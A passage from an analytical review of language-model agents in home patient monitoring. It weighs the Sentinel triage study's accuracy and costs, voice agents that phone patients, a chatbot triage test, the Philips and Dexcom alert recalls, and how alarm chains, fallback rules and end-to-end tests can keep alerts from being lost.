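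The physicians didn't review any of the 38 readings that Sentinel rated lower than the majority. In 25 of these the difference was minor, between "monitor" and "not an issue", but the clinicians had called the other 13 urgent or emergencies. Kim and colleagues argue that the consequences of under-triage are irreversible and those of over-triage manageable, so the low ratings were the more important ones to check. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, systematically under-triaged written descriptions of emergencies. ChatGPT Health is a different system with a different task, and Sentinel tended to over-triage, but the finding is a reason to examine Sentinel's low ratings closely.

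The original majority had rated nine of the 17 readings as "not an issue", and neither physician agreed with any of those nine ratings. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the panel had overlooked real problems and that the measured over-triage exaggerates Sentinel's errors. They may be right, but a panel that overlooked problems in these readings probably also overlooked some in the readings that Sentinel rated as harmless. The study counts Sentinel as correct on those readings, so its under-triage may also be higher than reported.

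To find the reasons for the other disagreements, Kim and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sort all 105 readings. The largest groups were big swings in blood pressure (25 readings), a decline over several days (20), low oxygen in someone already receiving extra oxygen (15), a long time without contact with the patient (about 15) and a recent discharge from hospital (12). Kim and colleagues argue that such an alert is useful even if the nurse disagrees with its level. By contrast, she learns nothing new from a message that blood pressure is over 140 in a patient whose pressure is always high.

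This defence is reasonable for a falling trend or a recent discharge. It is weaker for a reading of 121/75, a normal blood pressure that Sentinel could mark as dangerous because the patient's earlier readings had varied widely. The gap in contact also reflects the clinic's schedule, so Sentinel should alert a nurse to it once rather than every time the patient is weighed.

### The workload and cost of 1,000 readings a day

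Sentinel rated 33.2% of all 500 readings as urgent or emergency. At that rate, a clinic receiving 1,000 readings a day would get 332 alerts, 126 of them rated emergency. The fixed threshold would produce 558 alerts. If clinicians agreed with Sentinel's alerts as often as in the study, about 212 would need action and 120 would not. At ten minutes each, the 332 alerts would take 55 hours, a full day's work for about seven nurses.

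The true number of alerts is probably lower. In the 100 readings that Kim and colleagues used to test consistency, only 10.4% of ratings were urgent or emergency, which would mean 104 alerts per 1,000. The two sets of readings clearly had different mixes of sick and well patients, and the consistency set may be closer to an ordinary day.

If fewer readings needed action, a smaller share of Sentinel's alerts would be correct. In the main study, more than one reading in five needed action. If only one in 20 did, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, Sentinel would raise about 180 alerts per 1,000 readings, and only 44 of them, about a quarter, would be correct.

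Each rating cost $0.34 on average, ranging from $0.26 for a harmless reading to $0.47 for an emergency. At 1,000 readings a day, this comes to about $124,000 a year. That figure covers only the fee for using the model, not development, maintenance, supervision or the staff who answer the alerts.

Kim and colleagues suggest that matching Sentinel's coverage would take several full-time staff, but by their own timings, fewer might be enough. Even the slowest reviewer, at 28 seconds per reading, could rate 1,000 readings in under eight hours if ordinary software prepared the summaries. That person would miss more emergencies than Sentinel did and would need colleagues to cover nights and weekends. Still, a clinic deciding whether to buy an agent may be right to compare it with a better display and one extra nurse.

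The model would cost $124 a year for a patient who sends one reading a day and $372 for one who sends three. The health journalist Anuja Vaidya reports that ACCESS, a new payment scheme in Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, pays a clinic $180 to $360 per patient in the first year for each of its clinical tracks. Nothing indicates that AnsibleHealth takes part, and clinics have other sources of income. But at these prices, a clinic that relied on ACCESS couldn't afford to have the agent rate three readings a day for every patient. The clinic could use a cheap rule to skip plainly normal readings.

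### From past readings to live patients

Kim and colleagues designed Sentinel to pick up readings as patients send them, and they describe it as ready for deployment. The study used data from AnsibleHealth's working clinical systems, but its accuracy results all come from past readings, and no patient's treatment depended on Sentinel's ratings. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the agent could reproduce the results of TIM-HF2, and say that its effect on admissions and deaths is unproven.

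Kim and colleagues list other limits. All the data came from one company, and the results apply only to Claude Opus 4.6, so a clinic would have to repeat the evaluation before it changed the model. They didn't check whether the agent works equally well for patients of different ages, sexes or races, or evaluate the actions it recommends along with its ratings. Some patients contributed several readings, so the 500 readings carry less information than 500 readings from different patients would.

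AnsibleHealth paid for the study. Its founder and chief executive conceived it, designed the system and helped write the paper. The system is proprietary, so outside researchers would have to get the company's cooperation or build their own version from the published description. As of October 2026, there appear to be no published results from live use, no independent tests of Sentinel and no detailed outside criticism of the study.

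*From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2026) reviewed 93 systems for monitoring and care at home and found that only four had reached sustained use. All four analysed data, raised alerts or made recommendations, and left people in charge of the care itself. None of the 22 systems that could prepare or carry out an action had got beyond a pilot. Ragusa and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove autonomy held those systems back.

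Sentinel also leaves the response to people, at least for the readings it passes on. If the clinic hides the readings Sentinel rates as "not an issue", that rating in effect determines that nobody will respond to them. These made up 46.6% of all readings in the study. Of the 230 that were scored, the clinicians had rated 27 as needing at least a review.

AnsibleHealth plans a prospective study that will compare patients monitored by Sentinel, with and without its recommendations, with patients from an earlier period. This design has the same weakness as the study of automatic rapid response calls. Before the study begins, the company could run Sentinel silently alongside its current staff for several months and record which patients went to hospital in the days after each reading. Those records would provide a reference standard that doesn't depend on three clinicians agreeing, and the company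 could count how many of the patients who went to hospital had been rated as safe by Sentinel.

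## Agents that question the patient after surgery or an abnormal reading

Sentinel rates a reading from the patient's record, so it can't determine whether she feels ill or whether her cuff was loose. Nurses usually phone patients to ask, but researchers and companies have begun to use language models that talk to patients and help decide whether to involve a nurse.

### What a call can find out

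Suppose a 76-year-old man's cuff sends a blood pressure of 82/50 at seven in the morning. The American Heart Association's *Device & Program Guide*, written for patients in one home monitoring programme, lists a loose cuff and a moving arm among the causes of a failed measurement. It also says patients should not let anyone else use the device, and the reading might be his wife's. A caller can soon learn whether the low reading was real if he refastens the cuff and measures again after the recommended three minutes.

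The call can go in several directions:

- He feels well and the second reading is 124/76. The first was probably an error, though someone should look at tomorrow's reading.
- He is dizzy or has chest pain. He needs help whatever the second reading shows.
- He is confused. Low blood pressure can cause confusion, so his assurance that he is fine is worth little.
- Nobody answers. He may be in the shower, or he may have collapsed.
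- His wife answers. She can check on him, but she may say he is asleep without having looked.

Heart failure programmes have procedures for following up abnormal readings without a language model. *Structuring telemonitoring in heart failure care in The Netherlands* describes a national programme in which a nurse responds to an out-of-range reading with a text message or a scripted phone call. In *Supporting Heart Failure Patient Transitions From Acute to Community Care*, a trial protocol, clinicians can also wait for the next reading or consult another doctor.

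Calling patients after surgery or an abnormal reading takes up nurses' time. Nurses at UC Davis Health contact patients right away when a reading is outside its safe range, but their department also handles 400 to 500 patient calls a day (UC Davis Health, 2026).

### RECOVER asks 13 questions

RECOVER, the conversational agent for people recovering from gastrointestinal cancer surgery, asks about symptoms but takes no readings. These patients can develop sepsis or a leak at the surgical join, and may feel ill before a home device measures anything unusual.

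Yang and colleagues designed the system through interviews with five patients and seven online sessions with five clinical staff. The patients wanted quick answers, and one said that doctors need to be available "24/7". The staff wanted information that they could review quickly, and they worried that a long daily questionnaire would exhaust patients. They settled on 13 questions and gave each a colour:

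- Red: difficulty breathing, fever or chills, black stools, sharply increasing pain, reduced consciousness, and new pain or swelling in a leg.
- Yellow: wound problems, persistent diarrhoea, persistent constipation, nausea or vomiting, and being unable to tolerate food or drink.
- Blue: low mood and a reduced ability to do daily activities.
- Purple: anything else the patient wants to mention.

The colour depends only on the symptom, regardless of how bad the patient says it is. One doctor said that stoic patients may call their shortness of breath manageable when it needs serious attention. A patient who rates her breathlessness as 1 out of 10 therefore still gets a red mark. This protects patients who play down their symptoms, but, as with REMONI's fixed limits, someone who is always slightly breathless will be marked red every day.

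Some of the choices are debatable. Being unable to walk to the bathroom is rated only blue, although it could indicate serious infection in someone who managed it yesterday. The agent also asks the patient whether her level of consciousness has decreased, which a drowsy patient is unlikely to judge well.

### From the conversation to the dashboard

The patient starts each day's conversation by speaking to an Amazon Echo Dot smart speaker. GPT-4o asks the questions and follows up on symptoms, for example by asking when a pain started. It also receives earlier symptoms and summaries, so it can ask whether last week's trouble with eating has improved.

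The prompt forbids the model from assessing the patient's health. Staff had read a draft conversation in which the model told a patient that more frequent bowel movements weren't necessarily a cause for concern, and one of them called this "scary, even!" A patient who hears that reassurance may decide not to call the clinic.

After the conversation, the model extracts the patient's answers and writes a summary. The dashboard lists patients by severity and shows a coloured dot for each question. Nurses can click a dot to read that part of the conversation, which helps them catch a dot that is wrongly red. They have less reason to click a green dot, even if the model wrongly recorded the symptom as absent.

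Urgent symptoms move a patient up the list, but Yang and colleagues don't describe a message or call that would notify staff. If a patient reports black stools at six in the evening and the nurse next opens the dashboard at eight in the morning, the nurse sees the red dot 14 hours after the report. A patient who is too ill to speak gets no red dot, because the patient has to start the conversation. The agent is supposed to make clear that it isn't an emergency service, and Yang and colleagues consider language models particularly suited to non-emergency monitoring.

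### What the RECOVER pilot tested

Four clinical staff watched a recorded conversation and then used the dashboard to review an invented patient with abdominal pain and constipation. They rated the dashboard's usability at 93.75 out of 100. Five patients tried the speaker over Zoom and rated it 85. These scores show that people liked the design, but several had helped to shape it, and nobody had to find a deteriorating patient among dozens of others. Two of the four staff had doubts about whether the conversations were safe for patients.

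Patients told the agent more than they told researchers in a simulated call to the clinic. One mentioned a fever and another low mood, although neither was in the scenario they had been given. This is an advantage if someone reads the answers in time.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model asked all its questions. In 100 test conversations with a patient who felt well, GPT-4o covered only 56% of the 13 topics. During development, it had often treated "I'm feeling great" as an answer to every question. When the prompt made it list the status of each question before every reply, coverage rose to 93.9%, which still means it missed an average of about 0.8 questions per conversation. Ordinary software could keep the list and prevent the conversation from ending until every question had an answer. The model would then only word the questions and handle follow-ups.

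Finally, 15 patients used the system for 15 days after surgery. Two annotators read 200 randomly chosen turns from their conversations and found no hallucinations, misunderstandings or forbidden assessments. Yang and colleagues write that this "proves" the system had no notable risks, but that is too strong, because the true error rate could still be about 1.5% per turn. At that rate, a 15-turn conversation would have about a one in five chance of containing an error.

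The annotators also examined test questions designed to provoke mistakes. When a user said she was in extreme pain and asked for help calling 911, the agent replied that it couldn't call and that she should seek immediate help from a healthcare provider if the pain was severe, even though she had already said it was extreme. The annotators found no fault with this reply, but a clear instruction to dial 911 at once would have been safer. The paper doesn't report whether any of the 15 patients had a complication, or whether the system helped staff notice one sooner.

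### Cadence's agent calls the patient

Cadence, an American company, monitors more than 100,000 patients with long-term conditions, according to TechTarget's *Cadence captures $100M to expand RPM platform, AI agents*. Previously, a nurse or nurse practitioner checked in with the patient after an abnormal reading, according to Cadence's *Data & Articles*. Alerts went through an automated touchtone phone system, and clinicians dialled patients by hand.

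*Behind the Agent* (2026), a webinar announcement from the AI voice software vendor ElevenLabs, describes the replacement as a voice agent that calls the patient and asks about symptoms when a reading is out of range. The agent then either resolves the alert under Cadence's protocols or transfers the patient directly to a nurse on a 24-hour team. ElevenLabs doesn't say which language model the agent uses.

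When the agent transfers a patient, the patient reaches a nurse who can act. In *Registered Nurse*, an advertisement for a night post, Cadence asks nurses to follow standard telephone triage guidelines and to send emergency services when necessary. Cadence also promises that clinicians are "always in control of clinical decisions". That is hard to reconcile with an agent that resolves alerts itself, unless "control" means that clinicians write the protocols in advance.

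Overnight readings may be an important test for these agents. Readings that patients send between 11 pm and 2:59 am are 117% more likely to be abnormal, according to Cadence's *Outcomes Report*. This may be partly because people who measure their blood pressure at that hour already feel unwell.

ElevenLabs gives three results for the agent:

- The time to contact a patient fell by 97%. Without the earlier time, nobody can tell whether this means a fall from an hour to two minutes or from a day to 43 minutes.
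- Patients answered 47% more often than when staff called. If staff had reached half of their patients, the agent would reach about 74%, and a quarter of the calls would still go unanswered.
- The agent handled 250,000 calls in its first seven months, or about 1,200 a day.

None of these figures measures safety. ElevenLabs doesn't report how many alerts the agent resolved alone, how long patients waited for a nurse after a transfer, or how many patients went to hospital after the agent closed their alert. If it wrongly closed one alert in every 1,000 calls, that would be 250 mistakes in seven months.

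There appears to be no independent evaluation of the agent. Cadence has published research on its wider programme, but *Clinical and Engagement Results of a Nationwide Comprehensive Remote Patient Care* describes doctors, nurses and medical assistants who monitored readings and held visits by telephone. The 27% reduction in hospital admissions that Cadence cites comes from its research on the whole programme and can't be credited to the voice agent.

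*Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a voice agent will answer calls at all eight of the institute's North Carolina locations. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. This may save nurses a lot of time, but here too the result doesn't show whether the patients who reached the agent first got the right care soon enough.

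### Three chatbots and 50 respiratory emergencies

A voice agent that talks to a breathless patient has to recognise when the patient needs an ambulance. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this skill with written questions in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026, they put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. Two-thirds of the questions came from public enquiries by patients, and experts wrote the rest.

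A panel of five clinicians decided beforehand how urgent each case was and which warning signs an answer had to mention. The set contained 150 questions, split equally between low, moderate and high risk, and all the high-risk ones called for immediate emergency care. Two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled important disagreements.

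| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable, all questions | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 4 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Missed at least one essential warning sign, high-risk | 6 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Major safety error, high-risk | 4 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
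| Consistent advice when asked again, all questions | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

Even ChatGPT-5.5 rated four of the 50 emergencies too low. With so few cases, its true under-triage rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Most of the under-triage was by one level, such as advice to see a doctor the same day, which could still be too late for a patient with a blood clot in her lungs.

The high-risk results are also slightly inconsistent. Nobody can over-triage a case that already belongs in the most urgent category, so any answer that was neither acceptable nor under-triaged must have lacked a clear recommendation. By that count, ChatGPT-5.5 gave four such answers, but Xiao and colleagues report only two in the entire study. The other models' results have similar discrepancies. If the unexplained answers were under-triaged, the true under-triage rates are higher than those in the table.

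These percentages don't carry over directly to a monitored patient on the phone. Xiao and colleagues gave consumer chatbots a short prompt and kept only the first reply, even if that reply was a request for more information. An agent like RECOVER has a list of dangerous symptoms to ask about, and Cadence's agent calls because of a reading. The chatbots had neither, so these agents might under-triage less.

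But a written question also makes the task easier in some ways, because the patient has already chosen the relevant facts and put them into clear sentences. On the phone, she may forget to mention the pain in her leg, call her breathlessness "a bit of a cold" or run out of breath before she finishes. ChatGPT-5.5's median answer was 182 words, which would take over a minute to say aloud. A frightened patient may not take in a warning at the end, but a shorter answer might omit it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models shouldn't decide on emergency triage by themselves, and their results support the same limit on phone agents until someone tests them properly.

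### Patients who are hard to hear or cannot answer

A voice agent bases its triage decision on a transcript from speech recognition software. If a patient says "I can't breathe lying down" and the software transcribes "can't" as "can", the model receives the opposite of what she said. A strong accent, a weak voice or a television in the room could make this error more likely. A patient with hearing loss may also mishear the agent's question and answer "no" by mistake.

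Neither Yang and colleagues nor ElevenLabs gives an error rate for speech recognition, or compares patients with different accents or levels of hearing. RECOVER's annotators looked for misunderstandings, but they seem to have worked from written logs, in which a "no" transcribed by mistake looks the same as one the patient said. To find these errors, they would have had to compare the logs with sound recordings.

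The closest measured evidence is on whether older people can complete an automated call. Digital Watch's *Older patients report high satisfaction with AI blood pressure support* describes a study of a different voice agent with 2,000 patients, most of them 65 or older. According to *AI Aids Seniors In Reading, Reporting Blood Pressure At Home*, the agent reached 85% of patients. Of those reached, 67% completed the call and 60% took a valid blood pressure reading during it, or about 57% and 51% of all patients. Some people who dropped out may have been busy, so the figures don't measure hearing or memory problems. They suggest that a clinic should expect many incomplete calls, even from patients who aren't ill.

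That agent spoke several languages, which could help people whom other programmes exclude. One heart failure programme, described in *Real-World Impact of Remote Patient Management on Care Consumption and Care Time*, admitted only patients who could speak and read Dutch because its web application was only in Dutch. But an agent that speaks Turkish well may still misunderstand a patient who describes chest pain in Turkish, so its makers need to measure errors separately in each language.

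Better speech recognition helps less when a patient is cognitively impaired. *Frailty-Based Remote Monitoring in Older Adults With Heart Failure* describes a programme of about 568 older adults in which frail or cognitively impaired patients often could not fill in the symptom questionnaire. Relatives, home nurses or care home staff answered for them, and specialist nurses phoned to confirm the symptoms behind an alert. A voice agent could also call a relative first, but a relative who lives elsewhere may know no more than what is already in the patient's record.

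Developers could test for these problems before any patient is at risk. Actors with different accents could call the agent and describe the same emergency, some speaking quietly or giving confused answers. Developers could then count how often the agent transferred each group to a nurse.

### Which decisions a fixed rule can make

Some decisions don't need a language model's judgement. The blood pressure agent automatically transferred the call to a nurse or medical assistant if a reading crossed a set threshold or the patient reported a symptom such as dizziness or chest pain. A monitoring programme can test such a rule in advance, and the model can't override it.

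The rule still depends on software recognising the symptom. A patient may say "an elephant is sitting on my chest" without using the word "pain". For the few most dangerous symptoms, the agent could ask a yes-or-no question and let the patient press a key, as the automated system in Tele-HF did. This would avoid most speech recognition errors, although it wouldn't help a patient who couldn't hear the question.

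Programmes also have to decide who calls the ambulance. The HHS guide and Cadence both tell patients to call 911 themselves in an emergency. *Posthospitalization Follow-Up of Patients With Heart Failure Using eHealth Solutions* found similar instructions in several heart failure programmes. This works for a patient who is alert and near a phone. If the patient is confused or stops responding during the call, a fixed rule should bring in a nurse who can send help.

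Sending an ambulance whenever nobody answers would be unworkable. If 15% of Cadence's calls went unanswered, as in the blood pressure study, that would mean about 180 ambulances a day. The response should also depend on the reading. After a weight gain of 1.5 kg, the agent could try again in an hour. After an oxygen saturation of 78%, it could redial at once, then call a relative and a nurse, who would send emergency services if nobody could reach the patient. A timer should control these steps so that they don't depend on the model. The programme also needs to know where the patient is. The American Heart Association asks patients to take their devices with them when they travel, so an ambulance sent to a patient's home might find nobody there.

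Closing an alert needs the strictest rule, because a nurse may never look at that alert again. As in VitalAgent, the language model could raise an alert's urgency but not cancel it. Software would close the alert only if the patient herself answered, denied every symptom on the list and sent a normal second reading. Every other answered call would go to a nurse. Cadence's protocols may already contain such conditions, but ElevenLabs doesn't describe them.

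This rule would create a lot of work for nurses. If Cadence's patients behaved like those in the blood pressure study, they would answer about 1,000 of its 1,200 daily calls, and about 400 of those would end without a valid second reading. Nurses would have to take over all 400, as well as the calls in which a patient reported a symptom or the second reading was still abnormal.

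## Heart monitor alerts that never reached a technician

Between July 2022 and July 2024, monitoring software from Philips failed to pass some abnormal heart rhythms to the technicians who should have reviewed them. The failure did not involve a language model, but a model that judges alerts relies on similar handovers between programs to receive them.

### Two years of unrouted events

Doctors prescribe Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry to people who may have an irregular heartbeat, for example after unexplained fainting or a stroke. In the user manual, Braemar (2024), the Philips subsidiary that makes the equipment, describes a sensor in a chest patch that connects by Bluetooth to a Samsung phone. The phone sends ECG events over the mobile network to a monitoring centre. According to a Philips patient guide, technicians review the data day and night and sometimes contact the patient's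 doctor. Braemar warns in the manual that the device isn't designed for high-risk patients and that the ECG analysis "is not meant to be real-time".

A program called the Monitoring Service Application receives the events and passes them to the technicians. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, put the program's failure in its most serious class of recall. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists the kinds of events that should have led to a notification but did not:

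- atrial fibrillation
- pauses, in which the heart stops beating for a few seconds
- supraventricular and ventricular tachycardia, which are fast rhythms that start above or in the lower chambers
- second- or third-degree AV block, in which some or all of the heart's electrical signals fail to reach the lower chambers

The notice calls these episodes "algorithm-identified", so software had already detected them. They then went no further, and the patients' doctors heard nothing.

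The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), an entry in the agency's recall database, explains that a configuration problem had disabled a step called Secondary Analysis. It lists the cause as "use error", which suggests a setup mistake rather than faulty code. The FDA can revise the listed cause until the recall ends. The affected versions run from 6.5 to 7.4, so the problem apparently persisted through several updates.

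Only "a percentage" of events failed to reach the technicians, and the FDA doesn't say how large it was. This partial loss was harder to notice than a complete one would have been, because the technicians still had other events to review and no obvious reason to suspect that any were missing.

It is unclear how the fault was discovered. Philips (2025) attributes the discovery to "post market surveillance signals", meaning information a company collects once a product is in use, which could be a doctor's complaint or a routine check of the data. Philips describes itself as "acting fast" on such signals, but the fault had lasted about two years, and customers received a letter on 18 December 2024, five months after the affected period ended. MedTech Dive reported, based on the FDA's database, that the recall began on 20 November, but the database entry now gives 18 December.

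The FDA knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. A Philips spokesperson told the Dutch news agency ANP that the deaths "may be linked" to the device, according to NL Times, but the company argued that the devices had not harmed patients. A missed notification can delay treatment, and the FDA warns that the consequences may include death, although the software didn't cause the abnormal rhythms themselves. The reports don't show how many patients were harmed by delayed treatment, because some of those reported might have come to harm even with a prompt call, and other patients may have had a stroke months later without anyone connecting it to an unreviewed episode of fibrillation.

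The number of patients affected is also uncertain. The database entry gives the quantity as about 130,000 "with 41,282 customers" and lists one copy of the software. NL Times took these figures to mean 130,000 devices on the market and 41,000 in use. The customers are more likely to be doctors or clinics, since Philips asked customers to check lists of their patients, and the 130,000 may be patients or prescriptions. Without a clear total, nobody can calculate an injury rate from the 109 injuries.

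Philips offered to reprocess the old ECGs. Doctors had to log into a website and choose which, if any, of their affected patients to include. They would then get a report of any changes, or a message that there were none. Philips said it would not contact patients, so a patient whose doctor had retired or ignored the letter might never find out.

Even a newly discovered urgent event would appear only in the report on the website, with no call through the usual channels. By the time of the letter, the events were five to 29 months old. A phone call that week would have come too late for some patients, but it could still have helped someone with untreated fibrillation.

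### Why a good detector can sit in an unreliable chain

Testing the rhythm detection on stored ECGs would have produced the same scores before and during the fault, because the fault affected a step after detection. In VitalAgent's test, too, the detector found all 47 episodes, but only 12 produced an alert.

An alert can also fail at the last step, as happened with some glucose receivers made by the American company Dexcom. The receivers, which contain no language model, are meant to sound an alert when a person with diabetes has dangerously high or low blood sugar. According to an FDA database entry, defective foam or an assembly error let the speaker in some receivers lose contact with the circuit board, so the alert made no sound. Dexcom recalled more than 700,000 receivers worldwide (MedTech Dive, 2025). The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* cites at least 56 reported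 injuries and no deaths. Dexcom offered free replacements and told users to test the speaker every time they charged the receiver, but a speaker that passes can still fail before the next test.

A measure of the whole chain has to start with the emergencies and count how many get a timely response. The figures in this example are assumptions, not measurements:

| Step | Success rate | Emergencies lost at this step | Emergencies left, out of 10,000 |
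|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is wearing the device | 85% | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| The software detects the event | 95% | 425 | 8,075 |
| The alert reaches the caregiver's phone | 99% | 81 | 7,994 |
| Someone answers in time | 90% | 799 | 7,195 |

The chain works for about 72% of emergencies, although the product sheet could truthfully give a sensitivity of 95%. A perfect detector would raise the total only to 76%. Getting patients to wear the device 95% of the time would raise it to 80%, as would having staff answer every alert in time. If a routing fault cut delivery from 99% to 50%, the chain would work for only 36% of emergencies, and the detector's sensitivity would still be 95%.

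Multiplying the four rates assumes that the steps fail independently, but failures may cluster. At night, for example, a watch may be on its charger while the only nurse is busy. The chain would work for 85% of emergencies if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and for 69% if they never overlapped.

More seriously, patients who wear a device 85% of the time may wear it during fewer than 85% of emergencies. A patient may take off her watch to shower, where she is more likely to slip, or leave it beside the bed because an infection has confused her. If patients wore the device during only 60% of emergencies, the chain would work in 51% of emergencies. Researchers therefore need another source of information, such as hospital records, to count emergencies that happened while the device was off.

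### Detecting silence

A broken sensor can't report its own failure, so another component has to detect when it stops transmitting. Usually, the device sends a short message at regular intervals, say every five minutes, even when the patient is well. A server restarts a 15-minute timer each time a message arrives. If three messages in a row fail to arrive, the timer runs out and the server alerts staff to a technical problem.

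This signal would reveal a dead battery or a phone without coverage, either of which Braemar warns may stop important events from being sent. It wouldn't have revealed the Philips fault, because the events were arriving normally. To detect that kind of fault, software could count events at every step. If 1,000 events enter a program in a day, 700 go to technicians and 200 are recorded as duplicates, someone needs to find the other 100. A sudden fall in one kind of event, such as pauses, may also indicate a fault.

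A regular signal also doesn't show whether the patient took her morning reading, so the monitoring programme has to treat a missing reading as an event with its own deadline and response. The Berlin centre in TIM-HF2 contacted patients within 24 hours of a missed transmission. For someone who has just left hospital, a few hours might be a better limit. The software could first send the patient a reminder, then prompt a nurse to phone, and then contact a relative.

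Treating missing data as an event creates more work. If 5% of a nurse's 200 patients forget their reading each day, the nurse gets ten more tasks a day. A language model can help sort the gaps by likely cause, but it should receive an explicit entry such as "no data from 02:00 to 06:00" so that it doesn't treat the gap as a night without problems.

The alarm for missing data can also fail. An FDA recall entry describes Philips equipment that might not raise its "No Device Data" alarm after someone disconnected a ventilator. The only way to confirm that such an alarm works is to disconnect a device and check whether the alarm sounds.

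### Test alerts from end to end

Engineers can check most of the chain at once with an invented patient. They feed in a stored ECG showing atrial fibrillation at the point where real data enters, then check that an alert, labelled as a test, reaches a technician within the time limit. The test has to run on the live system because a separate copy might have the right settings when the live system does not.

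The invented patient also needs to have every type of event that the service promises to report. Suppose a fault drops 30% of fibrillation events at random. A single daily test has a 70% chance of missing the fault, but ten in a row would all miss it only about 3% of the time. The staff would probably find it within ten days, compared with two years at Philips. If a fault dropped only 1% of events, it would take about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it, so a clinic should compare event counts too.

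Most test alerts can end at a program that records their arrival, so that they don't add to alarm fatigue. But a few, perhaps one per shift, should reach a person, because a program can confirm that a phone received an alert even if the phone made no sound. These tests should come at unpredictable times, because a nurse who expects one at 9 am may respond faster than she would to a real alert at 3 am.

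### Acknowledgement, timers and a second recipient

The international standard IEC 60601-1-8 sets requirements for alarms on medical equipment. An amendment, IEC (2020), distinguishes systems that confirm that an alarm was delivered from those that only provide information. In a system with confirmation, a failure in communications or in a remote component must trigger a technical alarm. A remote receiver without this protection, such as a one-way pager, must carry a warning not to rely on it for alarms.

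The amendment also covers systems in which the recipient can accept or reject responsibility for an alarm. If the recipient does neither within a set time, the system records that nobody is responding and can redirect the alarm.

In a home monitoring programme, a nurse might get an alert about an oxygen saturation of 78% and have two minutes to accept it. If she rejects it or doesn't reply, the alert goes to a second nurse, and two minutes later to a supervisor. If each nurse answers 90% of alerts in time, and their failures are unrelated, at least one of them will answer in 99% of cases. That would raise the success rate in the worked example from 72% to 79%. The gain would be smaller if one emergency kept both nurses busy, or if the two-minute wait made the second answer too late.

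A nurse may also accept the alert and then be called to another patient, so her acceptance shouldn't close it. The software could start a longer timer and contact someone else if no one records an assessment of the patient within, say, ten minutes. In the telemetry case, this would have helped only if the technician's phone call had been part of the system, with a deadline and a named backup.

Compliance with the standard wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Philips fault. Each component may have worked as configured, leaving no communications failure to report. Keeping an alarm log for the organisation in charge is optional, but the amendment requires any such log to record the alarm settings and every change to them, and to be impossible to edit. It's unclear whether a disabled analysis step would count as an alarm setting.

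The standard also doesn't specify whether a device needs alarms, what should trigger them or what priority each should get, according to a summary by BSI, Britain's national standards body. Har-El's *Clause 1*, which gives the reasons for the standard's scope, explains that the standard can't give specific requirements for many important issues because it covers both simple home equipment and life-support machines. IEC (2014) offers separate guidance on passing alarms between components over a hospital's or clinic's network and redirecting them to another person.

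Those decisions are part of risk management, which ISO 14971 covers. The standard requires medical device makers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, reduce them, and keep collecting information after the product goes on sale. Makers have to consider a safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and finally warnings. A timer that alerts staff when the signal stops is therefore a stronger safeguard than a manual instruction telling patients to stay within mobile coverage.

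### When the model is slow, unavailable or different

The language model in a monitoring system usually runs on another company's computers. If the model must approve every alert before a nurse sees it, no alerts get through during an outage. REMONI avoids this by sending alerts without passing them through its language model. A system that uses a model to rank alerts needs a fallback rule for outages.

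The software can start a 60-second timer when it sends a reading to the model. If no valid answer arrives in time, an ordinary threshold rule decides whether to alert the nurse, and the software marks any such alert as not reviewed by the model. An answer outside the permitted urgency levels should also count as a failure. In Junca and Junca's fall detection study, one request in ten took more than 74 seconds, so a 60-second limit would have sent more than a tenth of the clips to the threshold rule.

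The timer also lets a manufacturer promise a maximum delay. IEC 60601-1-8 requires manufacturers to disclose how long an alarm can take to travel through a system with several components, and to test this under the heaviest load expected in normal use, so an average response time isn't enough. If a cloud service occasionally takes minutes to respond, the manufacturer can't easily state a maximum unless the software stops waiting after 60 seconds.

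Falling back to fixed thresholds requires enough staff to handle the extra alerts. At the rates in the Sentinel study, a clinic with 1,000 readings a day would go from 332 alerts to 558 if it lost the model. If the clinic had reduced its staff because the model filtered so well, the remaining nurses might not be able to cope. Switching the model off for a few hours in a planned exercise would show whether they could.

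A supplier's update to a model is harder to notice than an outage because the model still produces output. Google's newer Gemini models detected fewer falls than an older one given the same prompt. Conventional software can also change this way. According to the FDA database, a Philips patch changed the filter settings for mobile event notifications without any notice to the user, which led to correction letters in December 2025.

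A clinic can protect itself by using a fixed version of the model and keeping a few hundred past readings that clinicians have rated. Before switching versions, it runs both versions on these readings and pays particular attention to any emergency that the new version rates lower than the old one. It should repeat the check regularly, even if the supplier announces no change, and compare all alert settings before and after any software update.

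### A failure analysis for a chain with a language model

Engineers often list the ways each part of a system could fail and the consequences of each failure. The table lists these for an imaginary home monitoring programme in which a language model rates alerts and describes the patient to a nurse.

| Failure | Effect | How staff notice | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient takes off the watch | No readings arrive, and she may appear well | The deadline for a reading passes | Call the patient, then a relative |
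| The phone loses coverage | Alerts arrive late or not at all | The regular signal stops | Raise a technical alarm and resend stored data |
| A wrong setting disables a processing step | Some events reach nobody | Event counts don't match, or a test alert disappears | Restore the setting, reprocess old data and phone doctors about urgent findings |
| The model is slow or unavailable | Alerts wait in a queue | The request timer runs out | Apply the threshold rule and label the alert as unreviewed |
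| The supplier changes the model | Urgent readings may get lower ratings | Ratings of the saved readings change | Keep the old version until the new one passes |
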